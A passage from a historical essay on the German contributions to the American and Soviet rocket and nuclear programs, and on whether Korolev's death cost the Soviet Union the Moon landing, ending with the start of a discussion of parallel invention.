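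All of this work drew partly on German work. North American Aviation, whose engines powered the Redstone, Jupiter, Thor and Atlas, had learned to build large engines partly by studying the V-2's engine. Neufeld thinks the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space launcher by as much as a decade, although he adds that the United States and the Soviet Union had rocket groups before the Germans came.

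His figure of a decade refers to the V-2 technology, not to the value of von Braun's group to the United States. American firms would probably have gained much of that time from the missiles and documents even if von Braun had stayed in Germany.

### Who built the Saturn V

NASA took over the group in 1960 and made von Braun director of its new Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville. According to Dunar and Waring, Marshall inherited 4,670 employees from the Army, so the Germans who had come to Fort Bliss were at most about 3 percent of its staff. Marshall's workforce peaked at 7,740 in 1966. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its height, most of them at private companies. The German group was about 0.03 percent of that total, although its members held many of Marshall's most senior posts.

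Marshall was responsible for the Saturn V, but industry built most of it:

| Part | Builder | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Boeing, after Marshall had built the earliest ones | Lifted the rocket off the ground and through the lower atmosphere |
| Second stage | North American Aviation | Carried it almost to orbit |
| Third stage | Douglas Aircraft | Reached orbit, then sent the spacecraft towards the Moon |
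| F-1 and J-2 engines | Rocketdyne, a division of North American | Powered the first stage (F-1) and the upper two (J-2) |
| Instrument unit | IBM | Guided the rocket |

Several of the main technical choices also came from outside the group. Rocketdyne originally developed the F-1 for the Air Force. A committee under Abe Silverstein, from NASA's Lewis laboratory in Ohio, chose liquid hydrogen as the fuel for the upper stages.

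John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, campaigned for the flight plan that Apollo eventually used, in which a small lander separates from the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon. Marshall had preferred a plan that needed two Saturn V launches per mission. But in June 1962 von Braun surprised some of his own staff by backing Houbolt's plan. He warned that unless NASA decided very soon, the chance of a landing within the decade would "fade away rapidly". A NASA official who had wanted this outcome called von Braun's support a major element in uniting the agency.

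Von Braun's group also started early. In 1957 it proposed the rocket that became the Saturn I, with a cluster of engines and 1.5 million pounds of thrust, and by August 1958 it had money to develop it. In May 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing, the group had been working on big boosters for nearly three years and the Saturn I was five months from its first flight.

Von Braun's group also had far more money at the Marshall Space Flight Center than at Fort Bliss. The center's annual budget rose from $377 million in 1961 to $1.07 billion in 1963. Robert Marshall, a propulsion engineer there, recalled that the schedule and performance were fixed, so "we threw money at problems".

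### Testing the whole rocket at once

The group preferred to test a new rocket one stage at a time, flying the first stage with dead weight on top and adding working upper stages only after that succeeded. George Mueller, who took charge of NASA's human spaceflight in September 1963, thought this was too slow. He had come from a company that worked on Air Force missiles, and the Air Force had already tested its Minuteman with every stage live from the first launch.

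Mueller ordered the same for the Saturn V in a memorandum of 31 October 1963, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*. Von Braun later wrote in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the idea had seemed unrealistic to "the conservative breed of old rocketeers". In Air & Space's *A&S Interview*, Mueller remembers that von Braun's people tried to convince one of NASA's top managers that the idea was foolish, and that the manager heard them out and told them to talk to Mueller.

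The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 with all its stages working. On the second flight, in April 1968, engines failed on two stages, and NASA quotes von Braun as conceding that "with three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon". Marshall and its contractors traced and corrected the faults on the ground, and the third Saturn V carried the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon that December.

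An editor's introduction to Mueller's order credits it with saving at least several months. The old plan called for four separate flights and about 12 extra months of preparation. According to a NASA history quoted in The Independent, the date of the first landing depended on Mueller's method. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, just over five months before Kennedy's deadline, so a year's delay would have meant missing it.

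The actual time saved may have been shorter, because by late 1968 the rocket was no longer holding up Apollo. Apollo 8 flew without a lander because the aircraft company Grumman had not finished it, and no crew tested one in space until March 1969. A delay of a few months to the Saturn V would have partly overlapped with the wait for the lander.

### What the group added

Mueller could skip test flights partly because Marshall tested so much on the ground. Its engineers wanted every part, and then every complete stage, to pass tests under conditions harsher than those of flight. Contractors had to send hardware to Huntsville for testing even after testing it themselves. Testing made up half the cost of the Saturn project, measured in labour and materials. William Lucas, who later directed the center, conceded that "maybe we overdid it", but he thought NASA did too little testing afterwards.

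Marshall's laboratories could design and build almost any part of a rocket, which made it hard for a contractor to hide a problem or overcharge. When Marshall took over the Centaur rocket from the Air Force, it assigned 140 people to supervise the contract, compared with the Air Force's 8.

Some of these habits came directly from Germany. Gerhard Reisig, one of the engineers, said in 1989 that in America "we more or less continued Peenemünde" (quoted in Library of Social Science, 2017). Men who had worked together since the 1930s knew whose judgement to trust. According to a story told at Marshall, NASA headquarters once asked von Braun for the reliability of a Saturn stage. He telephoned five laboratory directors and asked each whether the stage would cause trouble. All five answered "Nein", and he reported a reliability of 0.99999.

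Only part of the systems engineering, the work of making all the parts of a complex machine work together, came from the group itself. Von Braun was very good at it in person. Colleagues describe him listening to specialists who could barely understand one another and then restating the problem so that everyone could agree. But in 1960 Marshall had no systems engineering office, and by 1962 it had too much work for its informal methods. The center created an office to coordinate the parts of Saturn and Apollo, hired Boeing to help integrate the Saturn V, and borrowed more than a dozen Air Force officers experienced in running large missile programs.

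Von Braun's team contributed significantly to the American space program, though less than the popular claim that it took America to the Moon suggests. Without the group, the United States would probably have had its intercontinental missiles at about the same time and its first satellite about six weeks later. The effect on the Moon landing is harder to judge. The large engines and the companies that built the stages would still have existed, but NASA would have had to assemble another organisation able to direct those companies, and it might have begun work on a large booster only after Kennedy's speech. A delay of one or two years seems plausible, which would have put the landing in 1970 or 1971.

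## Captured German specialists in the Soviet Union

Between 1945 and 1947 the Soviet Union brought in about 3,000 German specialists, several times as many as Paperclip recruited by the end of 1952. Their fields ranged from nuclear science to optics, and only a minority had university degrees (Mick 2010, *Serving Two Dictators*). Many of the nuclear scientists came in 1945, some of them willingly, but Soviet authorities deported most of the rocket engineers in a single night in October 1946.

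### Riehl's uranium

Nikolaus Riehl had been chief scientist of the Auer company, Germany's main producer of uranium metal. In May 1945 two Soviet physicists posing as secret-police colonels found him in a village west of Berlin and asked him to join them for a few days of discussions. He later wrote that the Soviets kept him for ten years.

Riehl's job was to make uranium metal pure enough for a reactor, at a former munitions plant in Elektrostal, east of Moscow. His group had only 14 German specialists, and its first equipment came from Auer. Riehl recalls in his memoirs that Avraami Zavenyagin, the secret-police general in charge of the German scientists, once asked the workmen where each piece of apparatus had come from, and every time the answer was Germany.

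Lowenhaupt points out in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that German scientists already had experience making and casting uranium metal. But the main improvements at Elektrostal started with other people's ideas. According to Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), a better way to purify uranium came from the Smyth Report, and two of Riehl's men had it ready for use by June 1946. A Soviet scientist suggested a better compound for making the metal, and a Soviet factory supplied a better furnace. Riehl's group was valuable because it could turn a published description into a working process within months.

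The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) estimated that the group had probably brought forward Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. This overlaps with the year that Kurchatov thought the captured German uranium had saved, because Soviet chemists could have developed their own process while waiting for uranium.

In November 1946, weeks before Kurchatov's first reactor started, the uranium metal contained nearly 100 times the permitted amount of boron, the impurity that had misled Bothe. A Russian history attributes the boron to a batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl remembered that Auer had kept its uranium oxide in a shed once used for boric acid, and concluded instead that Soviet officers had swept up dirt from the floor along with the oxide. Either explanation could be right, since boron got into the uranium in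 several ways.

The Soviet government clearly valued Riehl's work. After the 1949 test, it named only two people at Elektrostal Heroes of Socialist Labour, Riehl and the plant's director. By 1950 the plant had nearly 10,000 workers and no longer needed its German specialists.

### The institutes near Sukhumi

Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with his own laboratory in Berlin, said that Beria told him in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne thought that anyone who did so would never see Germany again, so he offered to work on enriching uranium instead. The officials conferred for half an hour and agreed. He and Gustav Hertz, a Nobel Prize winner who had pioneered isotope separation by gaseous diffusion in 1932, each received an institute in a former sanatorium near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

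The German specialists' work came too late to affect the 1949 bomb, which used plutonium. It mainly helped the diffusion plants. Two teams designed tubular filters, one under the chemist Peter Thiessen and the other under Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist. The tubes could more than double a plant's capacity, but the Soviets did not use them until their second plant. Hertz, Thiessen and the physicist Heinz Barwich also spent over a month at the first plant in late 1948, helping to get it working, though nobody told them its name.

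Von Ardenne was less successful with his own project, separating uranium isotopes with electromagnets. A Soviet team under Lev Artsimovich began operating its installation in 1948, while von Ardenne was still working on his in 1950.

| Group | Work | When it came into use | Part in the 1949 bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riehl | Uranium metal | 1946 | Fuel for the reactors |
| Thiessen and Reichmann | Diffusion filters | From 1949 | None |
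| Steenbeck and Zippe | Centrifuges | Prototype plant in 1957 | None |
| Max Vollmer | Heavy water | 1952 | None |

Vollmer, a physical chemist, designed a heavy water plant for Norilsk, in the Arctic, using a process that a Soviet chemist had proposed half a year before him. The plant filled with foam when it started up. The CIA believed it had greatly increased Soviet output, but Oleynikov calls it a worthless investment, and the Soviets closed it in 1962. The CIA may therefore have overrated some other German work.

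### Zippe's centrifuge

Of the Germans' research, the work on centrifuges for enriching uranium took the longest to produce results but spread the furthest. Max Steenbeck, a former Siemens director, had reached Sukhumi by writing to the secret police from a prison camp about his scientific background. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, came from another camp in 1946 and took charge of the experiments.

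An earlier Soviet centrifuge had weighed almost a ton, but Steenbeck and Zippe developed one with a light, thin-walled tube that stood on a needle. On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with the news that the project would end unless the group separated some uranium within a month, which it did with ten days to spare.

The work moved to a Leningrad factory in 1952, and the Soviet Union opened a full-scale centrifuge plant in the 1960s. Sinjov, a Soviet engineer on the project, later described the German machine as impractical and said his own team had made the remaining improvements. He accused Zippe of stealing the credit. But Zippe had spent two years in Leningrad working on short centrifuges with Soviet colleagues, so his contributions are hard to separate from theirs.

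The Soviet Union let Zippe leave in 1956. At a conference in 1957, he realised how advanced the Soviet work was and applied for a patent. According to the National Security Archive, the US Atomic Energy Commission hired him in 1958 to repeat his experiments at the University of Virginia. A company team of at most 15 people then built on his design.

The physicist Jesse Beams had also worked at Virginia, where he tried and failed to develop centrifuges for the Manhattan Project. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts R. Scott Kemp's finding that Zippe's group solved Beams's mechanical problems mostly with engineering known since about 1900. In 1941 centrifuges had received nearly four times as much American funding as gaseous diffusion, but all of it went to work under Beams. When he failed, officials concluded that the method did not work.

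Beams affected the pace of centrifuge development because nobody else in the project was working on it. A second team might have worked out how to build the machine years earlier. Once Zippe had shown how, others could learn from his reports, which were not secret at first. The United States began to restrict centrifuge research in 1960, but at least 20 countries have since built or acquired the technology.

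### Gröttrup's rocket group

Soviet engineers studied the V-2 before they met anyone who had built it. In August 1944 a search team collected wreckage from a German test range in Poland, and a small group in Moscow worked out the missile's layout within about two months. The V-2 was far ahead of anything the Soviet Union had planned, but the aviation minister saw no use for such missiles and broke up the group.

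The Soviet engineer Boris Chertok went to Germany in 1945 and set up a missile institute near the V-2 tunnels. The Americans had already taken Wernher von Braun, his senior staff and most of the documents. Chertok's best recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist from Peenemünde. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes how Gröttrup took charge of hundreds of Germans who redrew the plans for the V-2 and restarted production.

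On 13 May 1946 Stalin secretly ordered the missile work and its German experts moved to the Soviet Union. The Germans found out on the night of 21–22 October, when soldiers came to their homes. Trains took away some 2,300 specialists from many fields, with their families. Gröttrup came to lead more than 170 of them. Some of this group were based near Moscow at first, and the group was later based on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of the city that Kurt Magnus, one of the engineers, called a "Gulag-de-luxe".

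The group was most useful on the V-2, the missile it already knew. In autumn 1947 some of its members helped prepare and launch V-2s at Kapustin Yar, a new test range near the Volga. Chertok recalls in his memoirs that after one rocket flew far off course, Magnus and a colleague traced the fault to vibration and fixed it. The R-1, the Soviet-built copy of the V-2, made its first successful flight in October 1948, six years after the original's.

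Gröttrup's group designed the G-1, which would have flown about 600 km, twice as far as the V-2, and then the G-4, which was meant to carry a three-tonne warhead 3,000 km. The Soviet institute in charge reviewed the designs but built neither missile. Meanwhile, Sergei Korolev, the Soviet engineer who led the institute's long-range missile work, was developing rivals to both. His R-2 matched the range of the G-1 and entered service. But his R-3, designed for the same range as the G-4, never flew either, so the rejection of the G-4 does not show that it was a bad design.

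Gröttrup later refused to work on a new anti-aircraft missile, as did most of his group. He returned to Germany in 1953. The Germans who had agreed to work on it went home several years after the last of those who had refused.

### How the Soviets kept the Germans apart

On 31 August 1946 the armaments ministry created a branch of its rocket institute on Gorodomlya. RussianSpaceWeb says its purpose was to employ the Germans while isolating them from the institute's other work. The order came seven weeks before trains took the Germans to the Soviet Union, so the isolation cannot have been a response to disappointing results.

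The CIA found that the Soviet atomic program had set up parallel research groups, some mixed and some entirely Soviet, to work on the same problems. The Soviet groups received the German results and tested them before the program used them, but the Germans seldom received Soviet results. Gustav Richter, a physicist in Vollmer's group, suggested a new way of extracting plutonium. Another institute tested his idea, but nobody told him whether it had worked.

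The German specialists were not completely cut off from the rest of the Soviet program. Riehl sat on an official council that planned uranium production, and when Hertz asked about Soviet diffusion research, officials in Moscow sent a physicist to give a seminar at his institute.

The Soviets could check German and Soviet work against each other, and the know-how stayed with people who were not going to leave. But the Germans became less useful. Mick explains that their knowledge went out of date because they were cut off from Soviet research. They also learned that hard work did not get them home, since completing a project brought only a bonus and another project. After 1949, many leading specialists stopped offering new ideas, hoping their employers would decide they were no longer worth keeping.

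German specialists who knew secrets had to wait before they could go home. In autumn 1952 the Soviets gathered most of the German nuclear scientists at Sukhumi, took them off classified work and let them publish papers for the first time. The first group went home in March 1955, after a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years.

### Security, distrust and training

Security is the best explanation for the delay. According to the National Security Archive, Britain and the United States ran an intelligence program to identify German scientists in the Soviet nuclear project and find out when they would return. The CIA thought the Germans could have kept contributing substantially if the Soviets had let them into the military program, but that the Soviets considered this too risky. The risk was especially high because the Germans were going to leave. The United States had less to fear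 from von Braun's group, most of whom stayed and became citizens.

Mick found that the Soviet industrial ministries wanted research results from the German specialists and paid little attention to their political opinions. Soviet reports described many of the Germans as fascists, and in 1948 some at one factory celebrated Hitler's birthday. Yet one of these reports described a specialist with openly hostile views as a good worker.

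Professional rivalry probably harmed the Germans' position more. Riehl recalled that Soviet scientists accused Zavenyagin of preferring German advice to theirs. Beria came to Elektrostal in 1948 because of these complaints, during a wider campaign against Western influence.

The wish to train Soviet engineers best explains the parallel groups, which security alone did not require. In rocketry, this training was partly a necessity. According to Fourmilab's review of Chertok's memoirs, the shortage of German experts and documents forced the Soviets to take the technology apart and train their own people.

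### How much did they contribute?

Steenbeck dismissed talk of the Germans designing the Soviet bomb as nonsense. Oleynikov agrees that they did not design it but thinks German resources saved the program up to five years. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* cites unnamed analysts who put the time saved at perhaps five to ten years.

Oleynikov's estimate that German help saved the Soviet program five years covers materials as well as people. German firms had made much of the electronic equipment for the first Soviet test, and captured instruments equipped laboratories where scientists had been borrowing one another's meters. Five years is still hard to believe, because it implies that without this help the test would have come in 1954, long after Eastern European mines had eased the uranium shortage. The German scientists themselves seem more likely to have saved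 the program some months, nearly all of it through the work of Riehl's group.

Sources also disagree about how much the Germans contributed to Soviet rockets. The NSA's *Early History of the Soviet Missile Program (1945-1953)* says that captured missiles, factories and scientists gave the Soviet Union the nucleus of its program. War on the Rocks goes further and gives the Germans part of the credit for the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957. Chertok gives the Soviet engineers more credit. In *The Chertok Memoirs*, the historian Asif Siddiqi, who edited the English edition of Chertok's memoirs, calls them an extraordinarily rich resource, but Chertok was one of the engineers whose reputation was at stake.

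The Germans have a strong claim to credit for the R-1, which was a German design. Their claim is much weaker for the R-7, because the Soviet government approved that rocket in 1954, after Gröttrup had gone home. By then the German contribution was mostly what Korolev's engineers had learned from the V-2.

### Why von Braun led and Gröttrup did not

Von Braun had the stronger rocket group, with the people who had run Peenemünde, while Gröttrup had few of its senior staff. Gröttrup was still ahead at first. Mick points out that in 1946 he had better working conditions than von Braun and more say over what he worked on. By the end of 1948, Gröttrup's group had helped to launch V-2s and had designed a successor, while von Braun's was still short of money in Texas.

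In 1950 the US Army gave von Braun's group the Redstone missile to design and laboratories to build it in. The Soviet Union had already given that kind of responsibility to Korolev. The American armed services also competed with one another, so the Army could back von Braun while the Air Force backed Bossart. Gröttrup had to submit his designs to the institute where Korolev worked, and any missile the institute built for him would have used money and test stands that Korolev wanted.

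Passing over Gröttrup does not seem to have slowed the Soviet missile program. The R-7 flew its full range in August 1957, 15 months before the American Atlas did. Von Braun's group may seem hard to replace partly because the US Army gave it the kind of work Korolev's engineers did in the Soviet Union.

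## Sergei Korolev's death and the Soviet moon program

Sergei Korolev, who led the team behind the R-7, died on 14 January 1966. He was then in charge of the Soviet effort to land a man on the Moon, and his moon rocket, the N-1, had not yet flown. It later failed on all four of its launches, and no cosmonaut reached the Moon. Among these cases, this is the clearest test of what happens when a program loses a leader, because the loss was sudden, on a known date, and in the middle of the work. Whether his death caused the program to fail depends on the state it was in when he died.

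### What a chief designer did

A Soviet chief designer ran a design bureau, an organisation much like a Western aerospace company. Korolev's bureau designed rockets and spacecraft, but other bureaus, each with its own chief designer, supplied the engines, guidance systems and launch pads. Korolev headed the council where the chief designers coordinated their work, and he decided which bureaus got a share of it.

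He also had to persuade the state to pay, because the Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) describes how chief designers took their proposals to Party leaders and to a commission that coordinated the arms industry. These officials understood missiles but had little basis for judging space plans. They often approved several projects for the same purpose because they feared offending a designer's powerful friends. A designer who knew the country's leader therefore had a large advantage.

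Korolev, a former prisoner in Stalin's camps, gained direct access to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, by building a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. In February 1956 his R-5M carried one 1,190 km to a test range, where it exploded. Khrushchev visited Korolev's bureau a week later, and Khrushchev's son recalled that Korolev could telephone his father directly from then on. Korolev's R-7 rocket launched Sputnik in 1957, and in April 1961 a version of it carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. The government kept Korolev's name secret until he died.

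By 1965 Korolev was less successful. *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi's history of the program for NASA, counts eleven consecutive failed attempts to land an unmanned probe gently on the Moon from January 1963 to December 1965. Korolev's bureau was also working on three crewed programs, reconnaissance satellites, probes to Mars and Venus, and at least three ballistic missiles. Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general who supervised the cosmonauts, complained in his diary that Korolev "spreads himself too thin and tries to keep everything under his control".

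### Three years behind Apollo

The Soviet government approved development of a very large rocket in June 1960, without a clear purpose for it. Korolev made a Moon landing the rocket's priority only in July 1963. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon*, Khrushchev had been enthusiastic until Korolev told him a landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. In May 1964 an American Saturn I put a test version of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit, which alarmed Soviet officials. Khrushchev approved the landing program on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy had set the American goal.

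The United States took eight years and two months to get from Kennedy's speech to Apollo 11. At the same pace, counting from its own leaders' decision to go to the Moon, the Soviet Union would have landed in October 1972. The comparison is rough, since both countries had started on large rockets before their leaders chose the Moon, but it shows how much faster than NASA the Soviet program had to move to land first.

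The Soviet moon program had less money than Apollo. Siddiqi gives its cost as 4.5 billion rubles, or about $5 billion at the official exchange rate, while Apollo cost about $25 billion. The official rate is a poor guide to what rubles could buy from Soviet factories, so the real gap was probably smaller. The armed forces controlled much of the Soviet money and did not want a moon rocket. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, told air force officials in January 1965 that the country could not afford one. His successor, Andrei Grechko, refused a request for help, saying "I am against flights to the moon".

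### Chelomei and the flight around the Moon

Vladimir Chelomei, a rival missile designer, had a separate project to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. He lost his main supporter when the Party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race*. Korolev then campaigned to take over the project. In September 1965 a government commission visited both men's design bureaus. Chelomei's deputies showed it wooden models, while Korolev's engineers displayed at least ten metal models of their Soyuz spacecraft.

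In October the government gave Korolev the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon but kept Chelomei's rocket, the Proton. Korolev had wanted to combine this flight with the landing program. The compromise kept the two programs separate, with different rockets and spacecraft, although they relied on the same overworked bureaus. The leading designers wanted a flight around the Moon in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution, in November 1967, and a landing could not be ready by then.

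The personal ties that helped Korolev hold the program together also led him to make a choice that put the new project behind schedule. His engineers had designed a guidance system for the spacecraft when Nikolai Pilyugin, his closest ally among the chief designers, showed no interest in the job. Pilyugin then changed his mind and demanded it. His system was heavier and used more power, and Korolev's staff warned that it would delay the project by two or three years. Korolev chose it anyway, explaining that refusing would break an understanding the two men had kept for twenty years.

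### Glushko's refusal and the 30 engines

Korolev's worst quarrel was with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. The two had known each other since the early 1930s, and the secret police had forced them to denounce each other during Stalin's purges. In the early 1960s they fell out over which propellants the N-1 should use.

Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, a cheap and non-toxic combination that could lift a heavier load. But liquid oxygen has to stay extremely cold, so a missile that uses it cannot stand fuelled for long. Early versions of the R-7 took as much as 20 hours to prepare. Glushko preferred nitrogen tetroxide and UDMH, propellants that were toxic and less efficient but could stay in a missile for long periods, ready to fire. The armed forces wanted engines that used them, and Glushko hoped to use one design for both missiles and the N-1.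 He also wanted to avoid oxygen because his large single-chamber oxygen engines had exploded one after another on the test stand in the early 1950s.

In July 1962 a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks on the dispute and voted unanimously for the oxygen engines Korolev wanted. Glushko still refused to build them. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to reconcile them, but failed. Korolev gave the work to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

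Kuznetsov chose an advanced design called staged combustion. Many rocket engines burn a little propellant to drive their pumps and then discard the exhaust, but his sent the exhaust to the main combustion chamber, which wasted less propellant. American engineers had avoided this design for large engines because they thought it was beyond the technology of the time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, the design limited each engine to about 150 tonnes of thrust, compared with about 690 for the F-1 on the Saturn V. The N-1's first stage was to have 24 of these engines, but the number rose to 30 when the landing plan raised the rocket's payload from 75 to 95 tonnes.

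With 30 engines, a failure was likely even if each engine was reliable. If each works 99 percent of the time, all 30 will work on about 74 percent of launches, compared with about 95 percent for a rocket with five. The N-1 could fly without a few of its engines, but it needed a control system, called KORD, to detect a faulty one. KORD would then shut down that engine and the one opposite to keep the thrust balanced.

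Firing the complete first stage on the ground, as Marshall did with the Saturn V, was the best way to find out whether the 30 engines and KORD worked together. That required a large new test stand, which Korolev decided he had neither the money nor the time to build. Leonid Voskresensky, one of his long-standing deputies, objected so strongly that Korolev threatened to beat him with a stick. Korolev later apologised, but Voskresensky resigned in 1964. By the first launch, Kuznetsov's engines had run for more than 100,000 seconds in ground tests, but never all together on one stage.

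### The operation and the succession

Korolev entered hospital in January 1966 for what he expected to be a minor operation to remove a polyp. Boris Petrovsky, the minister of health, performed the surgery. Korolev had not told him that interrogators had broken his jaw in 1938, which made it hard to open his mouth wide enough for a breathing tube. Petrovsky found a malignant tumour larger than a fist. The operation took four hours, and Korolev's heart stopped half an hour after it ended. He was 59. Most doctors later thought he had only a few months to live anyway.

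Korolev's deputies met that night, and by five in the morning all of them had signed a letter proposing his first deputy, Vasily Mishin, as his successor. Dmitri Ustinov, the Party secretary in charge of defence, wanted to put an official above the chief designer to limit the bureau's power. The leadership took almost four months to confirm Mishin.

Mishin was a quick and respected engineer, but he was blunt and had little talent for politics. A week before the operation, a minister's criticism of the bureau had made him so angry that he wrote a resignation letter. Korolev heard of it in his hospital bed and told him to tear it up, because "ministers come and ministers go, but we stay in our business". After Korolev's death, Mishin had to deal with the same minister without him.

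### Four launches, four failures

The N-1 first flew on 21 February 1969, almost four years late. All four of its flights failed before the first stage finished burning.

| Launch | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | All engines shut down after about 70 seconds | Vibration broke a small pipe, the leak started a fire, and the fire damaged KORD's cables |
| 3 July 1969 | The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad | An oxygen pump in one engine exploded, probably because a loose piece of metal had got into it |
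| June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up within a minute | The exhaust of the 30 engines created a twisting force that the steering jets could not overcome |
| 23 November 1972 | The first stage exploded after about 107 seconds, just before it was due to finish | Disputed: either an engine pump failed, or switching off the six central engines caused a pressure surge that burst the propellant pipes |

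Accounts of the February failure differ. The NASA history describes a leak from a two-millimetre-wide pipe used to measure fuel pressure, while daviddarling.info's *N-1* says that a liquid oxygen pipe burst. Both give vibration as the cause. KORD had also switched off two healthy engines at the start, and the rocket flew well enough on the other 28 until the fire disrupted KORD, which then shut them down too.

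Firing the whole first stage on the ground would probably have exposed the vibration and the faults in KORD, and perhaps the problem that ended the 1972 flight. It might not have revealed the roll on the 1971 flight, because a test stand holds the rocket still and no air flows past it. Preventing the loose metal depended more on careful work in the factory.

In 1974 the government replaced Mishin with Glushko and suspended the N-1. Glushko then proposed a new family of giant rockets that would burn kerosene and liquid oxygen. Kuznetsov's engineers later perfected their engine, which had flown on the N-1 before it was ready, and an American company bought about three dozen from storage in the 1990s. Two of them launched a customer's Antares rocket in 2013, showing that the design could work, although another failed on the same type of rocket the following year.

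### Did Korolev's death cost the Soviet Union the Moon?

Those who think so can point to what his rivals did after his death. Glushko had repeatedly tried to replace the N-1 or its engines while Korolev was alive, and a review turned him down in early 1965. In 1967, with Mishin in charge, Glushko and Chelomei won approval for a competing moon rocket, the UR-700. The government cancelled it in 1968, but it had taken money and attention from the N-1, which was short of both. According to the NASA history, the chief designers no longer followed a single leader after 1966, and no one pushed projects as hard as Korolev had. Mishin inherited Korolev's title but lacked the influence Korolev had built up over twenty years.

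But Korolev had been unable to control his rivals either. Chelomei had run the program to fly around the Moon for more than a year before Korolev took it over, and Korolev still had to use Chelomei's Proton rocket. The late start, the split between the two lunar programs, the shortage of money, the N-1's 30 engines and the lack of a test stand all date from Korolev's lifetime, and he made several of the most damaging decisions himself. Johnson (1995), in *The Soviet Reach for the Moon*, considers the failure to perfect the Proton and the N-1 a core cause of the Soviet defeat, and also cites political intrigue and the lack of a concerted national effort.

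Glushko refused to work on the N-1 in 1962, when Korolev was in full command, and his absence may have done more harm than Korolev's death. Siddiqi argues that choosing Kuznetsov over Glushko doomed the N-1. Kuznetsov was new to rocketry and struggled to get access to test facilities, most of which Glushko's missile engines occupied. This would still mean that a few experts mattered. But Glushko might not have saved the program, because the engines he was offering would have lifted less and he had never made a large single-chamber oxygen engine work.

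The NASA history treats Korolev's death as a serious blow and says that Mishin suffered for his lack of political instinct. But it describes the program as already mismanaged in 1964 and 1965. It attributes the American lead at the end of 1968 to excellent management, generous funding and commitment by the state, and the Soviet position to "precisely the opposite".

A Soviet landing before Apollo 11 was almost certainly out of reach. In January 1969 one of Pilyugin's deputies reminded his colleagues that neither the lunar lander nor the ship that would carry it to the Moon existed in any form. The first four N-1s built for flight could not lift the 95 tonnes that the mission required. Engineers did not fire the lander's main engine until that February. In June, Mishin's most optimistic date for a landing was the end of 1970, and the CIA thought 1972 more likely. Kamanin estimated that the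 July explosion set the program back by another year or more.

To land before Apollo 11, a healthy Korolev would have had to beat Mishin's most optimistic date by about 17 months. The N-1 was still failing in November 1972, so he would have had to speed up the actual program by well over three years. Smithsonian magazine also describes a Soviet first landing as unlikely even if he had lived.

Had Korolev lived, he might have made a difference in the race to send a crew around the Moon, which the Soviet Union lost by months. The unmanned Zond 5 and Zond 6 circled the Moon in September and November 1968, but both had serious faults on the way home. Apollo 8 carried three Americans around it that December. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviet Union still had a real chance of going first in the middle of that year. A leader with more authority over factories and ministers might have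 made up the lost time. However, many of the delays came from the Proton rocket, which Korolev had not designed. By the end of April 1969, its three-stage version had failed on seven of its first thirteen launches.

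## The same invention in rival programs: the hydrogen bomb and other cases

Korolev's death shows what one program did after losing its leader, but no second team was building the N-1, so nobody can say how another designer would have done. That comparison is possible when rival programs invent the same thing, because each group's timing shows roughly when the invention would have come without the other.

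### How common is parallel invention?

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that researchers constantly make the same discovery independently, and he called such cases "multiples". He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are working on the problem. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many discoveries unpublished, and other people later made them again, according to the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Merton thought that even a discovery made only once would usually have been made by others too if the first announcement hadn't led them to stop. That is plausible but hard to check, because researchers who abandon their work after hearing that someone else has succeeded leave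 few traces.

Merton thought that individuals mattered. He described a scientific genius as equal to a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. He also warned that historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed, so they cannot say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely.

The best-known list of multiples is much older. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases. One, quoted in *The Technium*, is the discovery of sunspots by four people in four countries in 1611, soon after the telescope appeared. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, later critics attacked the list as vague about what counts as the same idea.

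Patent lawyers have had the same argument. The law professor Mark Lemley challenged the familiar stories of lone inventors in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. IPWatchdog (2011) objected to his use of James Watt's steam engine, arguing that if a court upheld Watt's patent despite an earlier one, the two were different inventions. This is a good objection in patent law, but it matters less for the pace of progress, because a rival engine that worked differently could still have pumped water out of a mine.

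A more serious problem is that a list of multiples shows only that they are possible. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to measure the rate, and concludes that about 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers have an independent twin. If someone else had only a 2 to 3 percent chance of finding a lost idea each year, it would more likely than not still be missing after 20 years. At 10 percent a year, the chance that it was still missing would be 12 percent. The hydrogen bomb's importance was unusually easy to see in advance, and Clancy thinks the higher rate is more realistic for such ideas because many more researchers look for them.

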